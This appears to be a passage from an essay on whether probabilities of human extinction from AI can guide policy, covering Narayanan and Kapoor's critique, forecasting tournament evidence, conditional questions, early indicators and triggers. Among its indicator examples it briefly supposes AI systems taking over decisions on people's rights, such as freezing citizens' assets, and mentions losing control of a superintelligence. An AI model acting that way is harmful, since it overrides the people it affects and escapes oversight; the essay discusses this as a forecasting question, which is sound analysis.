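
Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, think that governments should not use any of these figures. The essay reposts their 2024 article, which September's public p(doom) statements had made newly relevant. They object to probabilities of extinction from AI, which they consider guesses that look like measurements. They do not oppose forecasting itself, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

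They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but they can't tell from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because the system is purely physical, but there is no such theory of AI and society. The only way left is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which a sceptic has no reason to share.

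Their second argument is about legitimacy. A democratic government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. Banning the open release of AI models would burden companies and users, and a forecaster's 10% risk estimate would not be an adequate explanation.

Some evidence from the tournament supports them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The institute did not test specialists for this effect, though one of its employees expected it to be smaller for them. A method that can be wrong by a factor of a million, even if only for the public, needs more testing before a government relies on it.

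Forecasters have several answers. The most practical is that governments have to describe uncertainty, and words do this worse than numbers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recalls how American military chiefs assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They thought it had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds, and the invasion failed.

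Forecasting tournaments also show that people can forecast an event without an exact precedent. Greece's possible exit from the euro had none in 2015, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts of such one-off events were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. But the project's questions closed within months or a year or two, and extinction by AI resembles its closest comparison much less than Greece's exit did.

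The evidence on longer forecasts is thin. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Long-range skill therefore exists for some subjects. However, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

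The best answer to the argument about legitimacy is that it also applies to inaction. Allowing a company to build a dangerous system imposes a risk of death on people who could reasonably object to it. A government that does nothing is treating that risk as small enough to accept, even if it never states a probability, and it owes the public an explanation for this too.

This answer shows that governments must make a judgment, but not that a forecast of 3% or 10% is good enough to base one on. How much this matters depends on the policy. When the tournament asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their probabilities differed eightfold. A modest safety budget can therefore be justified under either group's forecast. A worldwide halt to AI development might be justified at 10% but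 not at 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the existing figures are not good enough to base a decision like that on.

### Conditional questions, early indicators and triggers

Forecasts can also help when people don't agree on the probability of extinction. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI catastrophe was, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by then.

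Readers can combine these figures with their own view of AI progress. Someone who thinks the rapid future has a 70% chance, and treats the slow one as the only alternative, gets

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8%

Someone who gives the rapid future a 20% probability gets an overall risk of 1.8%. The calculation is rough, since the real future may fall between the slow and rapid scenarios, but it separates disagreement about progress, which evidence will settle within a few years, from disagreement about danger. The comparison also matters to a government that could slow progress, because if the experts are right, moving from the slow future to the rapid one multiplies the risk by five. Nobody has yet been able to score that judgment about cause and effect.

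An early indicator is an event that would change people's estimates if it happened. To find good indicators, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, whose suggestions were turned into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their probability of extinction by 2100 if it happened and if it didn't.

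The best indicators are both possible and revealing. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%. One event has a 10% chance and would raise the estimate to 5.5%, while its absence would lower the estimate to 0.5%. The expected change is

0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points

A second event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. The expected change in the estimate is about 0.1 points, so the first event is more useful to watch for, although the second would be far more alarming.

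McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure of the same idea. Among questions with answers by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of their best questions was whether AI systems would take over decisions about people's rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The ranking is provisional because it relies on eight forecasters' quick estimates of very small probabilities. The experts and superforecasters both valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts seemed to care more about whether developers had succeeded in making AI systems safe.

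A trigger attaches an action to an indicator, as AI companies do when they promise stronger safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold. People who disagree about extinction may still agree on what to do if AI kills 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage in a single event. Such a trigger would also partly meet the demand for public justification, because the government would be responding to something everyone could see. The institute's median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of coming by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, which is high enough for a government to prepare its response now.

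Triggers are only useful if a smaller disaster comes before the large one and leaves time to act. Some panel members expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity, but others were less confident. Triggers also need exact wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.
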